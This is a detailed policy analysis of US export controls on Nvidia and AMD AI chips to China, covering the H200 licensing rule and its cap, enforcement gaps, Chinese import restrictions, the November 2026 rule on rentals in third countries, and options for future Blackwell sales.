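An exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use in the country. The US total covers the period from the product's first US shipment to the date of the licence application. The regulation measures both amounts in total processing performance (TPP), but counting chips gives the same result because both amounts are of the same product.

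BIS identifies a product by its total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption. The H100 and H200 therefore count as different products, and Nvidia can't use its large American sales of H100s to justify selling China more H200s.

#### Customers and remote users

The exporter has to confirm that the chips aren't for military or intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No company on BIS's main blacklist, the Entity List, may take part in the sale or get remote access to the chips. The exporter must also describe to BIS the buyer's physical security and customer screening.

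Many buyers are cloud companies that will rent out the chips. For these buyers, the exporter must list the intended remote users located or headquartered in China or any of seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The cloud company must also agree not to transfer the weights (learned parameters) of models trained on the chips to users the licence doesn't name, unless BIS authorises it. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from publishing a model trained on H200s for anyone to download, which is how it has released many of its models.

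#### Testing and payment

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the buyer or seller. It can test a sample it chooses from each batch. This is the easiest condition to enforce, because it applies while the chips are still in the country and BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

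Trump had promised that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America", as ArcaMax quotes his post, but the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the rule doesn't mention a payment. Instead, the day after BIS issued the rule, he put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of the H200 and MI325X. The chips must ship from the United States and pass a test there, so those made in Taiwan have to enter the country first and incur the duty, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains.

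The arrangement might not survive a legal challenge, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). But Nvidia and AMD benefit from it and are unlikely to sue. IAPS estimates that the arrangement could raise at most $6.75 billion, about 0.13 per cent of a year's federal tax revenue.

### What the rule means for a China-only Blackwell

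Even if it met the performance limits, a Blackwell chip sold only in China would fail two other requirements. The chip had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and shipments to China cannot exceed half of American shipments, which would be zero for this chip. The two requirements have different legal weight, however.

The sale date appears in the preamble, where BIS summarises and explains the rule, but not in the amendments to the regulations. Trade lawyers still treat it as a requirement, as in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China*. BIS would probably follow its own description, but it could stop doing so without amending the regulations.

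The cap is in the regulations themselves, among the certifications. Nvidia couldn't avoid it by selling a cut-down chip under an existing chip's name, because a chip with different performance figures counts as a different product. The exporter also has to explain any changes to a model's specifications since its launch.

| Condition | H200 | B30A (reported) | Half a B200, sold only in China | B300 |
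|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| On sale in the US by 15 January 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| US shipments that allow exports under the cap | Yes | None | None | Yes |

So the conditions other than performance are easier for the full B300 to meet than for a version designed for China. BIS could make the B300 eligible for case-by-case review just by raising the two performance limits, but it would have to waive or rewrite the cap to admit half a B200.

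Nvidia could also sell the weaker chip in the United States first. It would need to sell a million there to send 500,000 to China. US customers can buy full Blackwells, but some might still take the weaker chip if the price were low enough. The sale date in the preamble would then be the main remaining obstacle, which is why the date's weak legal status matters.

A sale is still legally possible, because BIS can grant a licence despite a presumption of denial. CNAS describes the rule as "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint". Forkast reported in July 2026 that the B30A was still under government review, eight months after the White House had reportedly refused it.

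### How many chips the cap allows

CNAS estimated in January that the cap would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. From Epoch AI's sales data, it put Nvidia's worldwide H200 sales at about two million. It assumed that 85 per cent had gone to American customers, since the United States had about that share of the world's computing power outside China. That gives 1.7 million American sales and, at half that number, a cap of 850,000. The same calculation for AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 41,000 H200s.

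McGuire puts the H200 cap higher, at about a million, because he treats all two million as American sales. CNAS calculates that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS approved every type of chip that meets the performance limits, including the H100. It considers this unlikely because the tariff covers only the H200 and MI325X.

A million H200s would increase the computing power China installs in 2026 by about 75 per cent, compared with using only Chinese chips. This estimate is based on Chinese output equivalent to about 1.3 million H200s, which combines Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei with IFP's allowance for other Chinese designers. McGuire's earlier estimate of a 250 per cent increase now looks too high.

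#### The same formula applied to Blackwell

The cap on the H200 limits sales fairly well because American customers have mostly moved on to newer chips. CNAS expected the cap to stay nearly flat, while IAPS expected it to rise by 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off. CNAS points out that the American lead widens if the number of chips China can buy is fixed while American computing power grows about threefold a year.

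A cap on Blackwell would work differently because American customers are still buying the chips in huge numbers, and every two they bought would allow one more to be sold to China. McGuire estimates that applying the formula in 2027 could allow the sale of 2.5 million GB300s, the version of the B300 that Nvidia pairs with its own conventional processor. He calculates that this would increase the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000 per cent.

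The percentage depends on how many chips China makes in 2027, which nobody knows yet. But 2.5 million B300s would be about seven times China's estimated output for 2026, and more than the 1.95 million B300-equivalents in IFP's scenario where China buys 45 per cent of Nvidia's planned output. The main danger in using the H200 rule as a precedent is therefore the share it allows, because half is generous for a product that American customers are still buying.

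A lower percentage would preserve more of the lead. The next table applies different caps to all American AI chips made in 2026, using the production estimates based on Epoch AI's figures. American users get 7.2 million B300-equivalents, Chinese companies make 0.35 million, and smugglers bring 0.38 million into China. The table assumes that China buys everything the cap allows and that manufacturers can make those chips without reducing supply to American customers.

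| Cap as a share of US shipments | Legal sales to China (million B300-equivalents) | US lead in new chips |
|---|---|---|
| No sales | 0 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 1.80 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 3.60 | 1.7 |

A 50 per cent cap on all chips would limit the United States to at most a twofold lead, because China could get one chip for every two that American users get. Excluding Rubin would leave a larger lead, which would grow as Rubin replaces Blackwell in American data centres. An advocate of sales who wanted a fivefold lead could still propose a Blackwell licence with a cap of about 10 per cent.

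### Whether BIS can enforce the conditions

BIS can count chips and test them before export. After that, it relies largely on reports from the exporter and the buyer. The rule lets BIS check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate but doesn't require buyers to admit inspectors to their data centres.

IAPS argues that BIS would have almost no leverage over a Chinese buyer that broke its promises. Nobody can switch off an H200 remotely, and a company that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips has little reason to fear being refused future licences. BIS could strengthen that threat by approving smaller batches, each conditional on how the buyer used the last. It would still have to discover the violation, and IAPS cites a description of the bureau's enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel".

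CNAS distinguishes between moving the chips and using them remotely. A buyer could pass chips to a barred company, and front companies can hide who the real buyer is. Huawei probably got its Ascend dies from TSMC this way, through a company called Sophgo. CNAS suggests that BIS require chips to report their location, using technology that Nvidia has reportedly developed.

Location checks would not prevent remote use, which is probably the greater problem. Large Chinese cloud companies are short of chips and have little reason to give them away, but they can easily rent computing time to the military or its contractors. Chinese law obliges companies to help the military and security services, so CNAS thinks it unrealistic to expect Alibaba to report customers whom the Communist Party wants to protect. It also cites research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology on companies that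 had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

McGuire makes a similar objection to the exporter's certifications. Nvidia has to vouch for customers such as Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, but the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that a certification is knowingly false. The supply conditions have the same problem. IAPS notes that an American customer whose order arrives late might complain to BIS, but a chip factory has no reason to reveal how it divides its capacity.

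#### The administration's case

The administration argues that selling to approved customers under security requirements strengthens national security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In the rule, BIS says the conditions will give it more information about the exports and keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding US capabilities. Officials also point out that the chips are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

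These arguments don't answer the objections about enforcement. But defenders of the policy can reasonably say that it doesn't rely entirely on Chinese promises. The performance limits, the cap and the laboratory test all apply before the chips leave, so they restrict what China gains even if every promise about customers is worthless. This defence is much weaker for Blackwell, because an unreliable buyer would have far more computing power to misuse.

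Critics also note that the H200, though it may be old by American standards, is better than what Chinese companies can make. At a House hearing the day after BIS issued the rule, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that more American chips could greatly help its AI and military ambitions, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

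### What BIS approved

Nvidia announced the first approval on 25 February 2026. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Warren objected in *Meeks, Warren Statement on Trump Administration’s Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales* that the approval undercut national security. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licensing records in November.

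By 11 May, BIS had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that companies had requested. Tencent and its subsidiaries got approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

The approved total is very close to CNAS's January estimate of the cap, which comes to about 881,000 when counted as actual chips instead of H200-equivalents. CNAS worked from round numbers, so the match is partly luck, but BIS may have been approving chips up to the limit. Forkast reported that BIS approved more sales in July, to the server maker Maginfra and to subsidiaries of the telecoms company ZTE and the software company Kingsoft. The cap could have had room for these sales if it rose with American sales, as IAPS predicted.

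If all the chips approved by May had been H200s and reached Chinese data centres, they would have provided about as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

#### Companies linked to the military

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all received approvals and are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr.

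These approvals don't necessarily break the January rule, which defines military users without referring to the Pentagon's list. But they show how narrowly BIS applies the military exclusion. If BIS licensed Blackwell under the same conditions, the largest Chinese cloud companies would probably qualify.

Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales to Chinese companies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The announcement does not name these possible fronts or describe the evidence against them.

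### How Beijing restricted the imports

Few of the approved chips reached users in mainland China. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

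Beijing had been discouraging imports since the start of the year. Chinese customs reportedly told its agents that H200s couldn't enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary", though CNAS found no formal ban. Such informal restrictions are easy to tighten or relax. CNAS suggests that the uncertainty gave Beijing leverage before a summit with Trump, kept up demand for Huawei's chips and preserved the option of cutting off American imports later. The White House adviser David Sacks had already noticed China "rejecting" the chip by January, according to a headline quoted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

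In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. The Information first reported this, and AsiaOne carried it in a Reuters story, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

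Beijing seems willing to import American chips for training models, which Chinese chips do badly, while reserving the market for running models for its own suppliers. A B30A, which is a Blackwell chip, would be better for training than an H200, so Beijing might admit more of them. The H200's poor sales are therefore weak evidence that China would turn down Blackwell chips.

They are also weak evidence of what Chinese companies want. By the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, which suggests that buyers need the chip.

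#### The chips in Hong Kong

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people quoted in the AsiaOne story. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Hong Kong can't supply enough power to run most of the licensed chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

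The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $30,000 each, the price implied by IAPS's revenue estimate, that would buy 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sold, or the sources may have exaggerated. The smaller figure fits better with several companies having received 10,000 chips each.

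If the stockpile is as large as reported, it matters more than the deliveries so far. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the export that BIS controls has already happened, and refusing further licences wouldn't bring the chips back. Beijing could admit them to the mainland at any time, which would add nearly as much computing power as IFP expected Chinese companies to produce in 2026.

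Small numbers of H200s had also entered mainland China through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to three people cited in the same story. These routes may have been used to avoid Chinese restrictions more than American ones. But a company that buys through intermediaries may not be the one that described its security and customer checks to BIS.

So few H200s are in use that the trial has barely tested the conditions on customers and remote access. Neither side can cite it as evidence of what Chinese buyers would do with a large number of licensed Blackwells.

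### Nvidia's halt

On 17 November, Nvidia announced a halt in shipments of all its licensed Hopper chips, without explaining why. It also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle). He could have been referring to pressure from either the US or the Chinese government.

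The $2.4 billion in sales was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, and a 25 per cent tariff on them would have raised about $600 million for the US government. Blackwell sales could be many times larger if Beijing allowed them, but Beijing could also stop them with a few phone calls to customs officials. Nvidia would then have to sell the chips elsewhere, which would be easy during a shortage but harder if it had made a less powerful version just for China.

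## Chinese use of Blackwell chips outside China

A Chinese company can use Blackwell chips outside China by buying them through a foreign subsidiary or renting time on chips that someone else owns in a third country. Smugglers also divert chips from third countries into China. At the start of 2026, US law clearly prohibited only the smuggling. BIS dealt with the subsidiaries in May and with renting in November.

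### Purchases by foreign subsidiaries

The worldwide licence requirement of November 2023 covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but from May 2025 the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule left some suppliers unsure whether the requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement only for the stronger class of AI chip, which includes Blackwell. The uncertainty therefore applied only to those chips.

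Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials feared companies such as Alibaba had used the gap to buy Blackwell servers through subsidiaries. Nobody has published a count of these purchases. Stanciuc describes them as legal, but BIS maintains that the 2023 requirement never lapsed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig agrees with BIS on the law in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, but acknowledges that the confusion could have led companies to break it by accident.

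The guidance of 31 May 2026 clarified the rules for new sales, so suppliers have to find out where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. But BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing chips already delivered "until further notice". Any subsidiary that bought Blackwells during the year when the rules were unclear has therefore probably kept them.

### Renting chips in third countries

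Before November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent thousands of B300s in Malaysia, even though it couldn't buy any. BIS concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS saw no export because the customer sends data to a distant machine and gets results back, but receives no hardware and no copy of any controlled software.

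BIS took a first step against this in January 2025 with its *AI Diffusion Rule*. In it, BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a Chinese-headquartered customer would use their services to train certain advanced models. BIS never enforced that rule either.

#### The threshold

The interim final rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before sending AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know the data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total. In US export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and Morrison Foerster notes that it then binds whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale.

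Dividing 12 million by each chip's TPP shows how low the threshold is.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

Twenty-eight B300 servers or two of Nvidia's Rubin racks are enough to exceed the threshold. In the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic typical of training, 223 B300s are about as fast as 500 H100s. At that speed, training Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, would take around seven years, so nobody could train a leading model below the threshold. Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

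BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a cluster over several buildings. But it counts unconnected sites separately, so a Chinese company could stay below the limit at each of many sites. Chips divided this way would be useless for a large training run but adequate for running finished models.

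#### Checks, exemptions and licences

Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Licences for the H200 already include a similar requirement.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. Its limits are hard to enforce, because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

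The rule allows renting under licence, and BIS will review applications case by case, whereas an application to sell Blackwells to a Chinese company still faces a presumption of denial. On paper, Alibaba therefore has a better chance of using 10,000 B300s in someone else's data centre in Malaysia than of buying them. BIS hasn't yet shown how it will use its discretion over rentals. McGuire told the Wall Street Journal that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. If he is right, the bureau in charge of the licences opposed requiring them.

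The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

#### When the rule takes effect

News reports disagree about the date. ABC News reported on 16 November that the rule "took effect immediately", while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave a delay of 90 days. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, got it right: the rule would take effect once it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which happened on 19 November. The 90 days are a grace period for data centres that already had Chinese customers. The remaining dates are:

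- 21 December 2026: the last day for qualifying shipments that were already on their way, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).
- 19 January 2027: public comments close.
- 17 February 2027: existing data centres need a licence to go on serving Chinese companies above the threshold.

A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants Rubin chips next year, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may fight BIS over those rentals.

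### Diversion into China

Before the November rule, it was already illegal to send a Blackwell chip from a third country to China without a licence. But a non-Chinese company in Malaysia or Singapore could buy the chips without a licence, so BIS often could not examine the buyer before delivery. The rule requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

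Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt in all five countries if the supplier meets reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while its local competitors wait for licences. Governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls under the rule.

Trade statistics give some idea of the scale of diversion. According to Nanos and colleagues, China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is far too high for those. Nanos and colleagues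 put the value of the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. That total is uncertain because prices are indirect evidence, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for most of the trade.

#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese technology companies. US officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed investigating possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. In November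 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, though he has since returned. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* that the department blacklisted the company later that month, so American firms now need a licence to sell to it.

The blacklisting came more than two years after the investigation began. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, in which case the delay was due as much to policy as to slow investigation.

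#### Chips that report their location

Some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips after export, ABC News reports. CNAS made a similar suggestion for the H200.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Delaying the reply can only make the chip look farther away, so a smuggler can't fake a nearby location without extracting the key.

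The location check is much less precise than satellite positioning, but it only has to distinguish Malaysia from China. Inspectors would still have to find out why a chip was offline and couldn't respond, but that would be far easier than visiting every data centre. As with the H200, though, the check can't detect remote use.

### How much computing power Chinese companies use abroad

Nobody has published a good estimate of Chinese use of Blackwell chips abroad. Garcia Herrero cites an IFP estimate, covering all chips, that rented foreign computing power makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027. About two-thirds of Chinese demand for foreign rentals goes to Southeast Asia.

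By the earlier count, China had about 520,000 B300-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding rentals. If rentals made up 23 per cent of a total that included them, they added about 155,000, or two-thirds of what Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Including them would reduce the American lead in total computing power at the end of 2025 from 7.6-fold to just under 6-fold. Much of the rented capacity is probably Blackwell, since operators were building these data centres while Blackwell was Nvidia's main product.

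Analysts can also estimate Chinese use from who owns and rents data centres. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of the working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 per cent. The range is wide because people outside the industry know little about who uses these data centres. The estimate also covers all data centres, including many with no AI chips.

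### Renting as a policy option

Washington could allow Chinese companies to rent Blackwell chips but not to buy them. The main advantage is that a cloud company can end access in minutes by closing an account, whereas BIS has almost no control over an H200 once it is in China. The provider also knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and can often distinguish training from other work by the heavy traffic between chips. A licence could limit the amount of computing power, expire after a few months and require the provider to report this information. American firms would keep the revenue and the customers.

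However, a Chinese lab that rents B300s gets better hardware than the B30A would have given it, without having to build a data centre. It can also train a model for three months, download it and keep running it in China on Huawei's chips after its rental is cut off. The ability to cut off access is therefore much less useful for controlling training than for controlling the running of models on rented chips, which the customer needs every day.

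*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) quotes John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, defending the November rule because advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His position is consistent, since a limit on China's computing power makes little sense if it ignores a fifth or more of the total. But someone who mainly wants leverage over Chinese AI companies could reasonably prefer to license some rentals, especially for running models. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond to the rule by training at home and running models abroad. American officials would then have the most control over running models, the work that matters least for catching up, but also over much of the labs' foreign business.

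Denying Chinese companies access to Blackwell chips abroad would also hurt other countries. Banks have lent $48 billion for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023, and American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators, according to Garcia Herrero. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. China could restrict rare earth exports, and its trade truce with the United States expires on 10 January.

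Nvidia and Chinese companies began to adjust before BIS published anything. Nvidia was already holding its cloud partners to a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese use, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026). Chinese companies hurried to reserve foreign capacity, according to three unnamed people in a Reuters story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

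Since then, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled. At IFP's estimated server price, that would buy about 190,000 B300s, though rental contracts also pay for buildings, power and profit. BIS may still license some of this business, so the delays are better evidence of suppliers' caution than of how much computing power Chinese companies will permanently lose.

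## Who sets the Blackwell limit and when it moves

BIS needs only a day to change the performance limit for chips sold to China, so in practice the president sets it. In November 2026, Donald Trump said he might let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips there in two or three years. By 9 December, Congress was close to passing a law that would forbid such sales for at least 18 months and set when BIS could next change the limit.

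### Five ways to set the limit

| Basis for the limit | What makes it move | Who controls that in practice | When a B300 would qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance ceiling | A new rule or law | BIS or Congress | Never, unless they raise the ceiling |
| Lag behind the US market | A product launch or the calendar | Nvidia, if the lag is in generations | Between now and 2028, depending on the lag |
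| Parity with Chinese chips | A better Chinese chip | Officials who judge Huawei's progress | 2029 at the earliest, on Huawei's plans |
| Cap on China's total computing power | New estimates of both countries' totals | Whoever makes the estimates | At any time, in limited numbers |
| Trade talks | A deal | The two presidents | Whenever they agree |

A fixed ceiling is the easiest to apply, but it eventually becomes pointless. In September 2025, Huawei announced plans to release the Ascend 970 chip in late 2028, with a TPP of about 32,000. If Huawei delivers it and the American ceiling is still 21,000, BIS will be blocking sales to China of chips slower than Huawei's own.

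A lag avoids this because the limit rises as American chips improve, but the lag has to be defined. If China may buy chips one generation old, Blackwell qualified as soon as Rubin shipped, and Nvidia could make a chip eligible sooner by launching its successor earlier. A lag in years is harder to manipulate, but the rule would have to specify whether it starts at a chip's announcement, first delivery or first large shipments, which can be a year apart. Neither kind of lag depends on what China could do with the older chip.

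AI Frontiers proposed parity with Chinese chips as the standard. Its weakness is that a chip's specifications don't show how many Huawei can make. If Huawei made 50,000 excellent chips in 2029, a parity rule would let Nvidia sell China millions of equally good ones, unless the rule also required Huawei to reach a certain production volume. American officials would have to estimate that volume from outside, and Huawei could exaggerate or hide its progress.

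A cap on total computing power limits quantity directly, but the totals are very uncertain. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than five times its lowest. The difference is larger than Huawei's output in 2026, so officials could justify generous sales or none, depending on which estimate they chose.

### What Trump and Bessent said

Trump's own standard for Blackwell sales is a time lag. In Shenzhen, he spoke to Fox News about selling the chips in two or three years, with the proviso "if I were here", according to ChinaTechNews. A few days later he told CNBC that chips are a business "where things become obsolete very rapidly", according to the transcript in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

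By 30 November, Trump was ruling out Blackwell sales to China, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). This is compatible with his earlier statement if he meant "not yet", but he has never said which chip must be on sale, or for how long, before he would allow Blackwell sales.

A day after a House committee published the H200 licences, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older chips needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). He was defending the existing policy against people who wanted to tighten it, so his remark doesn't support selling Blackwells.

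### A two-year or three-year lag

Nvidia began selling the B200 in large numbers around the end of 2024 and the B300 in the summer of 2025. A two-year lag from those dates would release the B200 in about January 2027 and the B300 in the summer of 2027, and a three-year lag would release each a year later. Trump's timetable is slower because his two or three years started in November 2026.

The next table compares the chips on each date with the best that Nvidia and Huawei expect to have by then. Nvidia said in March 2025 that Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, would double Rubin's 4-bit speed, which implies a TPP of about 280,000. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960, with a TPP of about 16,000, in late 2027. Until then, the table uses Huawei's older 910C, which has a TPP of 12,000, because the Ascend 950 planned for 2026 has a TPP of only about 8,000.

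| Release date | Rule | Chip released | Share of best Nvidia chip's TPP | Multiple of best Huawei chip's TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Two-year lag | B200 | 26% (Rubin) | 3.0 (910C) |
| Summer 2027 | Two-year lag | B300 | 39% (Rubin) | 4.5 (910C) |
| January 2028 | Three-year lag | B200 | 13% (Rubin Ultra) | 2.3 (960) |
| Summer 2028 | Three-year lag | B300 | 19% (Rubin Ultra) | 3.4 (960) |
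| November 2028 | Trump's two years | B300 | 19% or less | 1.7 (970) |

Under a two-year lag, China would get a chip several times better than anything it makes. But by November 2028, if Huawei keeps to its plan, the B300 would be only about 12 per cent faster than the Ascend 970 at 8 bits, and its memory would be slower. Trump's third year would move the date to November 2029, beyond the end of Huawei's published plan. Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, is due in 2028, but Nvidia hasn't published the figures needed to calculate its TPP.

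Both companies could miss their dates, but Huawei faces more risk of delay because it depends on scarce memory and on factories where most of the chips come out defective. If the 970 came a year late, the B300 would still have 3.4 times the TPP of Huawei's best chip in November 2028. A rule based on a calendar lag would allow B300 exports despite that gap, while a parity rule would block them until Huawei caught up.

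The H200 is the only real precedent. Nvidia began shipping it in mid-2024, and BIS opened it to case-by-case review about a year and a half later. The same delay would have opened the B200 to review in mid-2026 and would open the B300 in early 2027. If Washington follows this precedent, Blackwell sales could begin sooner than Trump suggested.

### Chips in trade talks

Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on renting chips took effect. The meeting, their third of the year, was friendly but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their earlier meetings had produced a framework for $30 billion of tariff cuts and extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

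George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reports that expectations had been low and that Jensen Huang, perhaps the strongest advocate of chip sales in Washington, had just resigned.

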